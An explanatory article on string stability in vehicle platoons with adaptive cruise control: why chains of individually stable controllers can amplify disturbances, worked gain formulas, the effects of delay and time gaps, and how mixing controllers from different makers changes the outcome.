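# Instability among automated controllers from different makers: vehicle strings, interoperability standards and AI agents

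## What it means for a chain of controllers to amplify a disturbance

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, that repeatedly measures something and acts to bring it to a target value. Controllers often form a chain in which each reacts to the one before it. A small change at one end can then become a large one by the time it reaches the other, even when every controller works as its designers intended. Engineers call this string instability when it occurs in lines of automated vehicles. Similar chains link power converters on an electricity grid, firms that order from one another along a supply chain, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take a series of actions towards a goal. The controllers in a chain may come from different makers who have never tested their products together.

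*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) describes a line of cars amplifying a disturbance. Seven cars of the same make, model and year used adaptive cruise control (ACC) to follow a lead car, with each ACC system relying only on its own car's sensors. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the drop in speed grew along the line by an average of roughly 23 percent per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, and its ACC then disengaged. If a leader travelling at 55 mph slowed by the same 6 mph and the drop kept growing at that rate, the eleventh follower would have to stop.

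### Each car settles down, but the dip still grows

ACC works by feedback: it compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference. In the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to their cars, a car's acceleration is the sum of two corrections:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − target gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The weights k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each error. The controller receives readings of the gap and the other car's speed after a short delay.

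A controller has individual stability if, left undisturbed, it returns to its steady state. In *Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Connected Vehicle Systems*, Zhang and Orosz (2014) call a line of cars plant stable if every vehicle behind the head vehicle approaches its speed when that speed is constant. Other engineers use "internal stability" for much the same property. This property does not limit how far a car's speed swings before it settles.

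Delay can amplify a disturbance when each car tries to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead. Suppose the leader slows by 3 metres per second and the follower responds a total of one second late. The gap shrinks by about 3 metres in that second, and to recover it the follower must drive slower than the leader for a while. The third car therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the second car did, and it also responds late. Every car eventually reaches the leader's new speed at the right distance, so every car passes the test of individual stability.

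A string of fixed length can amplify a disturbance and still settle down, which makes the fault easy to miss. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, simulated strings of 5 to 100 identical vehicles and disturbed the first vehicle. The last vehicle swung more in longer strings, although every string was stable in the ordinary sense. The paper distinguishes this from what it calls eventual instability, where strings beyond a certain length no longer settle.

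### A bound that holds for any number of vehicles

String stability means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one controller to the next along a chain of any length. Swaroop and Hedrick (1996), in *String stability of interconnected systems*, gave the idea its formal statement, which Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, restate compactly. Let xᵢ(t) be the deviation of vehicle i from its steady state at time t. The string is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of vehicles N,

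if |xᵢ(0)| < δ for all i, then |xᵢ(t)| < ε for all i and all t ≥ 0.

The definition is met if, for any limit on the later errors, there is a limit δ on the starting errors that guarantees it, and the same δ works for every line length N. Suppose each car enlarges an error by 20 percent. To keep the error under one metre after 20 cars, the first error must be below 2.6 centimetres, and after 50 cars it must be below about a tenth of a millimetre. No single δ works for every length, so the line fails. If δ could depend on N, the definition would exclude almost nothing. Darbha (1997) points out in *String stability of interconnected systems*, a Berkeley dissertation, that any finite platoon of individually stable vehicles would pass. (A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another under automatic control, with or without radio links.) No real platoon is infinite, but Darbha insists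 on all lengths because engines and brakes have limits, and a growing error eventually demands more than they can deliver.

The 1996 definition assumes that the vehicles start slightly out of place and are not disturbed again. Real vehicles also meet hills, gusts and a leader that keeps changing speed, so later definitions include disturbances that continue as the vehicles drive. Besselink and Johansson allow these disturbances to act on every vehicle at once but require the same bound for any number of vehicles N, so the guarantee still holds when vehicles join or leave.

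Amplification is usually measured by each controller's gain at a given frequency, which is the size of the oscillation leaving the controller divided by the size of the oscillation entering it. Definitions differ on which vehicles may amplify. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "strong string stability" for the strict definition, under which no vehicle's gain may exceed one at any frequency. Zhang and Orosz use a weaker, head-to-tail definition, which requires the last vehicle's oscillation to be smaller than the first's but allows vehicles in between to amplify. Three followers with gains of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 fail the strict test but pass the weaker one, because the product of their gains is 0.86. Passengers in the second follower still feel an oscillation 44 percent larger than the leader's.

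If a car reacts only to the vehicle in front, its gain in speed depends on that car alone, so its maker can check the strict version without knowing which other cars will be in the line. A head-to-tail result applies only to one line-up and may no longer hold when the car that did the smoothing changes lanes. Whether the strict check needs only one car's settings also depends on the quantity compared. In the formulas of Qiu and colleagues, the ratio of successive speeds contains the settings of one car, while the ratio of successive errors in the gap contains the settings of two.

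Testing a string by disturbing only one end can also mislead. Stüdli and colleagues simulated vehicles that respond to both the neighbour ahead and the neighbour behind. Lengthening the string did not increase the last vehicle's peak response when they disturbed the first vehicle, but it did increase the first vehicle's peak response when they disturbed the last vehicle.

The size of an error is commonly measured in two ways. The L2 norm measures its energy and is the square root of the squared error added up over time. The L∞ norm is the peak, the largest error at any moment. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) connects the L2 norm with how a disturbance dissipates along the line, and the L∞ norm with overshoot and therefore collisions. A disturbance can grow along the chain by one measure while staying bounded by the other.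 Stüdli and colleagues reproduce an example in which each member of the chain has half the time constant of the one before. The peak rises along the chain, but the disturbance gets shorter so quickly that its energy stays bounded.

The gain per stage, at the frequency where it is largest, measures growth in energy. It also measures growth in peak size if the follower's response to a brief jolt never changes sign. If the response does change sign, the peak can grow by more than the gain, so Darbha treats a gain below one at every frequency as necessary but not sufficient for string stability.

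Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026) use a peak-based definition of string stability in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*. Each follower's speed must stay within a fixed margin of the range of speeds its predecessor has had so far, widened if necessary to include the follower's own starting speed. The margin is the same for every link and every length of platoon, but the margins can add up along the line, so Trakas and colleagues need a separate proof that speeds and gaps stay bounded for any number of vehicles. They also warn that string stability does not rule out collisions. A platoon may damp small changes in speed and still crash in hard braking, because a vehicle's brakes can supply only so much force, whatever the controller commands.

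### Two spacing rules, and the use of radio

Whether a line of cars amplifies a disturbance depends heavily on the distance each car tries to keep. The fixed-distance rule sets the target gap to a constant d, while the fixed-time-gap rule sets it to d + h × the car's own speed. Here h is the time gap, which many authors call headway: the seconds a following vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds adds 45 metres to the standstill distance d.

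In the earlier example, the follower responds one second late to a drop of 3 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the delay. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the lower speed shortens its target gap by 4.5 metres, so the car has no lost distance to recover and can slow to the leader's speed without going below it. Besselink and Johansson describe this effect as filtering. A follower that perfectly tracks a fixed distance copies every change of speed at full size, while one that perfectly tracks a time gap follows a smoothed copy of its predecessor's path. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* that a car that holds a fixed distance and measures only the gap will amplify disturbances at some frequency, whatever linear controller it uses.

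However, a time-gap rule does not guarantee string stability. The model fitted to the cars that Gunter and colleagues tested uses such a rule, and with a gap of 1.5 seconds and a sensor delay of only 0.1 seconds, it is string unstable if the weights k₁ and k₂ are small enough. Longer gaps also take up more road and reduce the fuel saving that makes platoons attractive to truck operators. Besselink and Johansson put that saving at up to ten percent in experiments.

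Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) can keep gaps short by adding radio data from other vehicles to adaptive cruise control. In the design of Qiu and colleagues, a follower measures distance and relative speed with its own sensors and receives the predecessor's acceleration by radio. When the car ahead brakes, its acceleration changes first, then its speed, then the gap, so the follower can respond before its radar measures a drop in speed. Other designs send the leader's motion to every vehicle in the line. The benefit depends on the radio link, and Trakas and colleagues, whose own controller doesn't use radio, list delays, lost packets and changes in which vehicles are connected as the link's weak points.

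### Origins in automated highways

The idea came from attempts to fit more cars onto a road by having computers drive them close together. Darbha's dissertation describes the early work. In the 1960s, Levine and Athans proposed a scheme in which the command to each vehicle depended on the position and speed of every vehicle in the string, which required a lot of data for a long string. Others then tried controllers that used local measurements, including Peppard, whose 1974 paper has "string stability" in its title, and Caudill and Garrard. They found that when vehicles keep a fixed distance and have no information about the leader, the gain from one gap error to the next rises above one. Shladover added information from the lead vehicle and obtained a stable string.

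Earlier researchers worked with conditions on frequency response and mostly left string stability itself undefined. Darbha, who signed early work as D. Swaroop, defined it in terms of errors over time while at the California PATH programme, a University of California project on automated highways. A 1996 paper by Darbha and Hedrick, Darbha's supervisor, extended the definition from vehicles to a general class of interconnected nonlinear systems. Researchers have since applied the idea to steering. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026), for example, addresses the risk that each vehicle in a bend may stray further from the path than the vehicle ahead of it.

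Darbha's general theory dealt with identical systems, and the seven cars behind Gunter's leader were also identical, so amplification does not require a difference between makers. According to one of Darbha's theorems, a chain is string stable if every member returns to its steady state fast enough on its own and the coupling between members is weak enough. This leaves open whether coupling alone causes amplification, or whether a mixed string, one whose members run different control rules or have different physical dynamics, adds a danger of its own. If coupling alone is the cause, a maker could deal with the problem by keeping the gain of its own product below one. If differences also matter, makers would have to work out together which data they must share, and what they must promise about how their controllers behave, for a disturbance to shrink along a line that none of them designed.

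## Why identical stable controllers can amplify: the mathematics

In the standard model of adaptive cruise control, three numbers decide whether a line of identical cars amplifies a disturbance: the two weights k₁ and k₂, and the time gap h. With a time-gap rule as its target, the model is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − d − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

where d is the gap at standstill. Any positive k₁, k₂ and h give individual stability, so string stability has to be checked separately.

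### The gain of a single car

Suppose the cars are cruising steadily and the car ahead begins to speed up and slow down slightly at ω radians per second, so that each full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. Let u be its deviation from the cruising speed, v the follower's deviation, and y the deviation of the gap. The constant d drops out, which leaves

dv/dt = k₁(y − hv) + k₂(u − v)  and  dy/dt = u − v.

In a steady oscillation, taking a derivative amounts to multiplying by jω, where j is the square root of −1. Eliminating y then gives

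v/u = (k₁ + jωk₂) / (k₁ − ω² + jω(k₂ + k₁h)).

The gain per stage is the size of this ratio:

gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₂ + k₁h)²).

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use the same formula to judge a commercial system. The gain stays at or below one when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Expanding the squares, cancelling what the two sides share and dividing by ω² turns that requirement into

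ω² + k₁(k₁h² + 2k₂h − 2) ≥ 0.

Fast oscillations pass easily because ω² is large. Slow ones decide the matter, since ω² can be as close to zero as we like. The inequality therefore holds at every frequency exactly when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

*Nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles with limits on acceleration* (Davis, 2013) credits this condition to Liang and Peng. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) derives it from a broader model that also covers ordinary cruise control. Both terms on the left contain the time gap h, so no choice of weights can satisfy the condition when h is zero.

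### A worked example

Gunter and colleagues illustrate an unstable string with k₁ = 0.2 per second squared, k₂ = 0.2 per second and h = 1.5 seconds. Without any delay, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 2.25 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.05, about half the required 2. The gain exceeds one for every oscillation slower than 0.44 radians per second (a period of about 14 seconds). It peaks at 1.12 near 0.30 radians per second (a period of 21 seconds).

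A driver would hardly notice a speed swing 12 percent larger than that of the car in front. But if each of ten following cars amplifies the swing by that much, a swing of 1 metre per second in the lead car grows to more than 3 metres per second in the tenth follower (1.12¹⁰ ≈ 3.1).

The same ten cars smooth out quick disturbances. At one radian per second, or one swing about every six seconds, each car passes on 30 percent of the disturbance it receives. That is why Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found a commercial system string unstable but still saw moderate-sized platoons of it dampen some disturbances in simulation. A test that uses only short, sharp changes of speed may not reveal the instability.

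The growth stops if the time gap rises to 2.32 seconds, which at 30 metres per second adds about 25 metres to every gap in the line. Drivers usually can't select a time gap that long. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.8 to 2.2 seconds as the typical range in ISO standards for adaptive cruise control. A car with these weights would amplify slow swings at every setting in that range.

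The other solution is to keep the gap at 1.5 seconds and react more strongly to differences in speed. Raising k₂ from 0.2 to 0.52 is enough. Setting k₂ = 1/h satisfies the condition for any positive k₁, because the second term alone then equals 2. If the car had no delays, a maker could make even a very short time gap string stable this way.

Weights fitted to real cars tend to be low. Shang and Wang use k₁ = 0.053, k₂ = 0.293 and h = 0.937 seconds, calibrated on road data. The left side is then about 0.6, and string stability would require a time gap of 2.7 seconds. They simulated nine such followers behind a leader whose speed varied between about 21 and 24.5 metres per second. The last follower's speed varied between about 17 and 28 metres per second.

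### Sensing delay and engine lag

Real cars need time to measure and time to respond, and the two kinds of lateness have different effects. In the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to their test cars, the controller receives the gap and the other car's speed δ seconds late but knows its own speed at once. Repeating the derivation with this delay gives

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2 + 2δ(k₁h + k₂).

The delay increases the threshold on the right-hand side, and the increase is greater when the weights are large. In the worked example, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required time gap from 2.32 to 2.42 seconds, and a delay of 0.5 seconds raises it to 2.85 seconds.

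Engine lag means that the car's acceleration approaches the commanded value gradually. The lag τ is the time in seconds that the acceleration takes to get about 63 percent of the way to a new commanded value. For fixed weights, lag does not change the threshold as long as τ is no more than 1/(2(k₂ + k₁h)), which is about 0.75 seconds in the example. This is because the threshold depends on very slow oscillations, which an engine with a half-second lag can still follow almost perfectly. However, lag raises the peak gain of a car that has not met the threshold. The table gives the results of these formulas for k₁ = k₂ = 0.2.

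| Delay or lag | Peak gain at h = 1.5 s | Growth over ten cars | Time gap that stops the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 3.2 times | 2.32 s |
| Sensing delay of 0.5 s | 1.34 | 18 times | 2.85 s |
| Engine lag of 0.5 s | 1.25 | 9 times | 2.32 s |
| Engine lag of 1 s | 1.67 | 170 times | 2.45 s |

A maker is free to choose other weights, so the more useful number is the shortest time gap that some choice of weights can make string stable. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, answer this for a car that carries out every command up to τ₀ seconds late. Their proof rests on two requirements. One is the condition without delay, which sets a floor under the weights and which we can rewrite as k₂ + k₁h/2 ≥ 1/h. The other is a ceiling, because a late controller that reacts too strongly will overshoot:

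k₂ + k₁h ≤ 1/(2τ₀).

The floor forces k₂ + k₁h above 1/h. Weights that satisfy both requirements therefore exist only if 1/h is smaller than 1/(2τ₀), which means

h > 2τ₀.

A car that responds half a second late needs a time gap of more than one second. To follow at 0.8 seconds, a car must respond in under 0.4. The proof shows that any gap above 2τ₀ is long enough with suitable weights, and that those weights also make each car individually stable.

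The same factor of two appears in other results. Davis reports that an engine lag can be at most half the time gap, and that a car can tolerate a lag that long only when k₂ = 1/h. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) studies a controller that exactly tracks a delayed version of the time-gap rule. A platoon using this controller is string stable if and only if the time gap is at least twice the delay, whatever the controller's gains.

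So raising k₂ can't solve the whole problem once the car has any delay. Better tuning can reduce the required gap to about twice the delay. A smaller gap requires faster hardware or additional information, such as radio data on the acceleration of the car ahead.

### Why a fixed distance fails with every linear controller

Setting h to zero turns the time-gap rule into a fixed-distance rule and the condition into 0 ≥ 2. No pair of weights can satisfy that. A more elaborate linear controller would not help either, as Seiler and colleagues proved under these premises:

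- All vehicles have the same linear dynamics, in which a force changes the speed and the speed changes the position.
- All vehicles use the same linear control law.
- The target distance is constant.
- Each controller knows only the distance to the vehicle directly ahead.

The last premise still holds if the controller also uses the difference in speed, because that difference is the rate at which the gap changes, and a controller that measures the gap can already calculate it.

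The proof looks at the gain G(ω) from one gap error to the next. At very low frequencies G equals one, because a car that holds a fixed distance has to copy the slow movements of the car ahead in full. At very high frequencies G approaches zero, because no car can shake back and forth arbitrarily fast. A known theorem on feedback loops then constrains everything in between:

∫ ln G(ω) / ω² dω ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards.

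The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the car damps errors and positive where it amplifies them. The car must damp the fastest errors, so part of the integral is negative. Since the total must be zero or above, another part must be positive, which means G exceeds one at some frequency. A designer can move the amplification to another frequency or spread it over a wider band with a lower peak, but cannot remove it.

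Physically, this is a follower overshooting because it reacts late. It happens even without a sensing delay, because the follower must match the leader's motion but can respond to each change only after the gap has started to widen or shrink.

Seiler and colleagues give an example with a fast actuator (a lag of 0.1 seconds) and a controller that combines the gap error with its rate of change. The gain peaks at 1.21 at a frequency of 0.93 radians per second. They then simulated six cars with a target gap of 5 metres. The leader accelerated from rest to 20 metres per second over 12 seconds, and the cars farthest from it had the largest gap errors. An ordinary acceleration like this one has most of its energy at low frequencies, where the gain exceeded one.

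### Which premise each remedy drops

A time gap drops the premise of constant distance by letting the follower trail the leader by h seconds. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) shows where the proof then breaks. The theorem on the integral needs a loop with two pure integrations, and feeding the car's own speed back into the controller removes one of them. In the standard ACC model the integral equals −πh/2 instead of being at least zero, so a longer gap allows more damping overall. The integral does not determine which frequencies are damped, which is why a car with h = 1.5 seconds and weak weights still amplifies slow swings. A time gap also takes up road space and requires each car to measure its own absolute speed, not just its motion relative to its neighbour.

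If every car receives the leader's position, the assumption that each controller knows only the vehicle ahead no longer holds. In their example, Seiler and colleagues split the control effort equally between the error relative to the car ahead and the error relative to the leader. This halved the peak gain from 1.21 to 0.605 and kept the effect of a disturbance bounded for any number of vehicles. Following only the leader would stop disturbances from spreading, but a car would then not react if the one ahead braked unexpectedly. They therefore regard the mixture as a compromise between limiting disturbances and safety.

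Letting each car also respond to the gap behind it drops the same premise without any radio. Seiler and colleagues consider cars that react equally to the gaps in front and behind, with no term that accumulates past errors. The line then behaves like a row of carriages joined by springs. If every car meets the same steady headwind, the last gap stretches enough to pull one car, the gap ahead of it enough to pull two, and the first gap enough to pull all the cars behind it. The response to disturbances therefore still grows without limit as the line gets longer.

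Differences between vehicles can help prevent amplification, but they are not enough in general. If one car's gain peaks where another's dips, the product of the gains might stay small. Qiu and colleagues obtain string stability at a fixed distance by giving the cars different control gains, although their cars also exchange acceleration by radio. With identical gains, the same scheme copies each error at full size. Middleton and Braslavsky (2010), in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control*, extend the impossibility result to unequal vehicles, to cars that communicate with a limited number of neighbours, and to sufficiently small time gaps. They assume only that all the cars share some limit on how fast they can respond and on how slowly they may settle.

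The remaining premise is linearity. Seiler and colleagues mention nonlinear control as a possible way around their result, but real cars are nonlinear regardless of how their controllers are designed.

### What linear theory leaves out

In one case in the table above, a disturbance grows 170 times over ten cars. At that rate, a ripple of half a metre per second would grow to 85 metres per second. Real cars would reach the limits of their engines and brakes long before that, and the gain formula would no longer apply. Linear theory can therefore predict that small disturbances grow, but not what happens once they are large.

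A limit on acceleration can also cause collisions in a line that passes the linear test. Davis simulated ten followers with a time gap of one second and no delay, and capped their acceleration and deceleration at 1 metre per second squared. The leader alternated between the two limits every ten seconds. Cars collided with some weights that satisfy k₁h² + 2k₂h > 2. Choosing k₂ = 1/h prevents the followers from reaching the cap, because each one's acceleration is then a running average of its predecessor's. When the leader slowed from 32 metres per second to a stop, the followers also needed k₁h² > 1 to avoid a collision. Any car has some limit, but these cars slowed only by reducing engine power, so the numbers don't apply to a car that can brake hard.

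Trakas and colleagues warn that capping the output of a controller designed without limits can invalidate the proof that it avoids collisions. Their design includes the limits from the start. Each car adds a margin to its gap when it is travelling faster than the car ahead. The margin is the difference of the squared speeds divided by twice the deceleration that every car in the platoon can achieve even on the steepest slope and under the worst disturbance. When a car falls behind with its engine at full power, the controller temporarily allows a larger gap error. In simulations with up to 100 followers of different masses and limits, the largest deviation from the leader's speed barely changed in longer platoons, although the cars at the rear responded later.

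Ordinary cruise control is an extreme case, with a gain of zero. It holds a set speed regardless of the car ahead, so no disturbance passes through it. When Shang and Wang simulated such a car behind a slower leader, it hit the leader after 41 seconds.

Their model blends cruise control and ACC smoothly according to the gap between cars. Because the blend is nonlinear, the weights in the linear condition change with the gap, so a line of cars may be string stable at one gap and unstable at another. For the fitted car described above, the blend was string stable as long as the switch to ACC began at a time gap of about 1.7 seconds or less.

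Linear analysis also assumes that disturbances are small enough for a straight-line approximation to hold, which may fail at disturbance sizes that matter in practice. Korbmacher and colleagues studied a nonlinear rule in which each car adjusts its time gap towards a target, and which the linear condition classifies as string stable for every positive setting. They added random error to every car's measurement of its gap and simulated cars on a ring road. Traffic stayed smooth when the errors were small. Above a critical level of error, stop-and-go waves appeared and sustained themselves, so a rule can pass the linear test and still fail under noise. This transition cannot occur in a linear model, where random error makes the traffic jitter but does not affect the stability condition. The simulated errors were uncorrelated from moment to moment, and the researchers varied their size freely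 instead of measuring it on real sensors, so the result does not show how often production cars come near the critical level.

Finally, the gain per stage describes how a single disturbance changes as it passes down the line, but leaves out disturbances that act on every car at once. This omission matters even within linear theory. Farnam and Sarlette compare two requirements. The weaker one allows a disturbance on a single car and requires every gap error to stay within a fixed multiple of it. The stronger one allows disturbances on all cars and limits the total energy of the gap errors relative to the total energy of the disturbances.

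A time gap can satisfy the weaker requirement, but it cannot satisfy the stronger one if the controller responds to a constant gap error with a constant command, as the standard ACC model does. The problem again occurs at low frequencies, where the gain is close to one even in a string-stable line. If the leader accelerates slowly and steadily, each follower needs the same constant gap error to match that acceleration, so the total error grows with the number of cars. Farnam and Sarlette prove that adding integral action, a term that keeps increasing the command while an error persists, can meet the stronger requirement if the time gap is long enough.

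## Whether mixing different controllers makes matters worse

Even identical cars can amplify a disturbance. Mixing cars from different makers does not make this worse if the cars have no radio links and each reacts only to the car ahead. A mixed string of such cars never amplifies a speed swing more than an equally long string made up only of its worst car. The effect of mixing is less simple when cars also react to those behind them, or when they use radio data from vehicles that follow a different control rule.

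### Gains multiply along the line

In such a chain, each car's speed gain depends on its own settings and delays alone. If the first follower has gain g₁ at some frequency and the second has gain g₂, a swing of 1 metre per second in the leader becomes g₁ in the first follower and g₁ × g₂ in the second. After N followers,

total gain = g₁ × g₂ × … × g_N,

with every gain taken at the same frequency.

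Makers therefore don't need to consult one another. If each keeps the speed gain of its own car at or below one at every frequency, the product of the gains cannot exceed one, whatever the mix, order or length of the line. As with a single car, this rule also keeps the peak of a disturbance from growing if no car's response to a brief jolt changes sign.

A particular line of cars may not need every car to meet this rule. Suppose that at some frequency one kind of car has a gain of 1.12 and another has a gain of 0.85. One car of each kind gives a combined gain of 1.12 × 0.85 = 0.95, so the pair damps the swing even though the first car breaks the rule. Two cars of the first kind and one of the second give 1.12 × 1.12 × 0.85 = 1.07, so the three amplify it.

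Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *String Stability of Heterogeneous Platoons with Non-connected Automated Vehicles*, simulated three followers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) behind a leader whose speed oscillated. The second follower amplified the error in the gap and the third damped it, leaving it no larger than the first follower's. A platoon of vehicles identical to the second follower would have been string unstable.

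Rearranging a fixed set of cars does not change the swing in the last one, because the cars' amplification factors have the same product in any order, and order mattered little on a test track. Order does affect how large the swing becomes in the cars between the first and the last. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) examines automated cars of the kind now on sale, which don't cooperate by radio. Where these cars were numerous and clustered together, the 95th percentile of amplification from the first vehicle to the last reached about 3.5 at 10 metres per second and about 1.4 at 20. A lane reserved for automated cars would create such clusters, so the extra capacity it offers depends on the cars being string stable at the speeds driven there.

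### Cars that peak at different frequencies

Unlike cars can amplify less than identical ones, because their gains may peak at different frequencies. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, derive formulas for the frequency and height of each car's peak. In the notation of the standard ACC model, let S = k₁h² + 2k₂h − 2, which is negative for a car that amplifies. Then

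peak frequency ω* = (k₁/k₂) × √(√(1 − k₂²S/k₁) − 1)

peak gain = k₁ / √(k₁² − ω*⁴).

The car in the earlier worked example (k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, h = 1.5 seconds) has a peak gain of 1.12 near 0.30 radians per second. A more responsive car with k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 0.4 and a time gap of 0.75 seconds has the same peak gain at 0.60 radians per second. A string of ten cars of either kind amplifies its worst frequency by a factor of 3.2. A string with five of each amplifies no frequency by more than a factor of 2.3, because the two kinds peak at different frequencies.

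This is also why mixing controllers cannot make such a chain worse than one in which every car uses the controller with the highest peak gain. At any frequency, the product of the cars' gains is no larger than the product of their peak gains, which is no larger than the highest peak raised to the number of cars.

### How a few cars can damp many

Some cars can damp more than their share and offset others that amplify. Slow oscillations are the hard part, because every car's gain is close to one there. Expanding the gain formula for small ω shows that each car's effect then depends on a single number,

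c = (k₁h² + 2k₂h − 2) / k₁,

and that the line can damp slow swings only if these numbers do not add up to less than zero. The car from the worked example has c = −4.75. A car with k₂ = 1/h has c = h², which is 2.25 at a time gap of 1.5 seconds, so two such cars are not quite enough to offset one example car. At a time gap of 2.2 seconds c rises to 4.84, and one car is enough. In this case it offsets the example car at faster oscillations too.

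Bahavarnia and Taha used the same idea to find how few controlled cars could steady a ring of human drivers. Their standard driver is only slightly unstable, with a peak gain of 1.024, but 24 such drivers in a row amplify a swing nearly 1.8 times. The controlled cars were identical, and their weights had to stay within set limits.

The number needed depended on whether the total gain around the ring had to stay at or below one at every frequency, or whether the only requirement was that no disturbance on that particular ring keep growing over time.

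| Drivers on the ring | Cars needed to keep total gain at or below one | Cars needed to stop growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 identical | 5 | 4 |
| 24 varying by up to 15 percent | 6 | 5 |
| 12 varying by up to 5 percent | 3 | 1 |

Random differences between the 24 drivers raised the number of controlled cars needed for a stable ring by one. The position of the controlled cars did not affect the ring's stability, because the cars' gains multiply and the product is the same in any order.

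One controlled car steadied twelve drivers, but with very little margin. Deviations in position were 28 percent larger than with three controlled cars. The smallest change in the model's coefficients that could make the traffic unstable was 92 percent smaller, so if the model described the drivers with even a modest error, the real traffic could be unstable. The weaker requirement also applies only to a ring with a fixed number of vehicles near steady flow, so meeting it does not establish string stability.

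*Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings* (Wang, 2018) proposes adjusting a single car's settings, and only when needed. A roadside system receives that car's settings by radio and estimates those of the unconnected cars around it. When the system detects a disturbance ahead, it sends the car new weights and a new time gap. The car returns to its usual settings once the disturbance has died down. This worked in a wide range of simulated situations, even though the estimates were imperfect and the simulated cars differed from the model used in the calculation. Unlike the gain limit, the scheme requires rough knowledge of how other makers' cars behave.

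### Gap errors and deliberate differences

The product rule is about speed, and errors in the gap behave differently when settings differ. If a line accelerates steadily at a metres per second squared, each car in the standard model settles into a constant gap error of

a × (1 − k₂h) / k₁.

A car with k₁ = 0.4, k₂ = 0.5 and a time gap of 1.8 seconds has a gap error of 0.25 metres when it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. A car with k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.3 and a time gap of 2.4 seconds has an error of 1.4 metres at the same acceleration. Neither car amplifies speed fluctuations at any frequency. Yet if the second car follows the first, the gap error grows by a factor of 5.6 from one car to the next, and if they swap places it shrinks by the same factor.

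Wang and colleagues define strict string stability for mixed platoons as keeping this ratio below one for every pair of neighbouring cars. If two cars have different errors under steady acceleration, the ratio will exceed one in one of the two orders they can drive in. A maker does not choose which cars its customers follow, so it cannot guarantee strict string stability on its own.

I would not read much danger into this ratio by itself.

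The second car's own settings cause its 1.4-metre error, whichever car it follows. Errors do not build up along the line as long as the speed swings don't grow.

Differences between controllers can even make gap errors shrink where identical settings could not. Qiu and colleagues do this for cars that keep a fixed distance by planning how the settings change from car to car. Suppose every follower gives a weight of 1 to the gap error and 0.5 to the predecessor's acceleration, which it receives by radio. Their condition for shrinking errors then holds if the square of the weight on the speed difference increases by at least 1 from each follower to the next. At the minimum increase, a weight of 1.6 at the first follower becomes 3.4 at the tenth and about 10 at the hundredth. An earlier design without radio needed weights that grew in proportion to a car's position in the line.

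The scheme works only if the cars are in the planned order, so each car needs information about the settings of the one ahead. Cars that differ only because they come from different factories would meet the condition only by luck. The scheme also reduces gap errors but makes some swings in speed larger. According to the paper's formula for speed, the first follower in this example amplifies some swings by about 10 percent. Over ten followers, a swing at 0.67 radians per second grows by about 60 percent.

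### Influence in both directions, and limits on braking

If cars also react to the car behind, no car has a gain of its own that its maker could certify, because its motion depends on everything behind it as well. Hao and Barooah (2010), in *Control of large 1D networks of double integrator agents*, studied such a line at fixed distances, with only the first vehicle knowing the planned speed. They calculated the stability margin, the rate at which the slowest error dies away. When every vehicle gives its front and rear neighbours equal weight, the margin lies between

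(1 − 2δ) × π²b / (8mN²)  and  (1 + 2δ) × π²b / (8mN²).

Here m is the typical mass, b the typical weight given to speed differences, N the number of vehicles, and δ the small fraction by which masses and weights may vary. The length of the line affects the margin far more than differences between vehicles do. Differences of up to 5 percent change the margin by at most 10 percent, while doubling the length cuts it to a quarter.

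The margin depends heavily on the balance between the weights each vehicle gives to the speeds of the cars ahead and behind. If every vehicle raises its weight on the car ahead by a small fraction ε and lowers its weight on the car behind by the same fraction, the margin becomes roughly εb/(mN). With 100 vehicles and ε at 10 percent, that is about eight times the margin of the balanced line. Shifting weight toward the car behind instead makes a long enough line unstable.

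*Mistuning-based Control Design to Improve Closed-Loop Stability of Vehicular Platoons* (2008) had used the name "mistuning" for small deliberate changes of this kind, with a similar improvement for long lines. The settings differ between a vehicle's response to the vehicle ahead and its response to the one behind, but in Hao and Barooah's optimum all vehicles have the same settings. Hällström (2025), in *Using Heterogeneous Control Strategies to Achieve Length-Independent Behavior in Platoons*, instead varies the control strategy along the line to prevent resonance as the line grows.

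Tilting the weights on position and speed by the same proportion keeps the margin from shrinking as the line gets longer, so the line can return to its steady state faster. But it also makes the line much more sensitive to outside disturbances than one with balanced weights.

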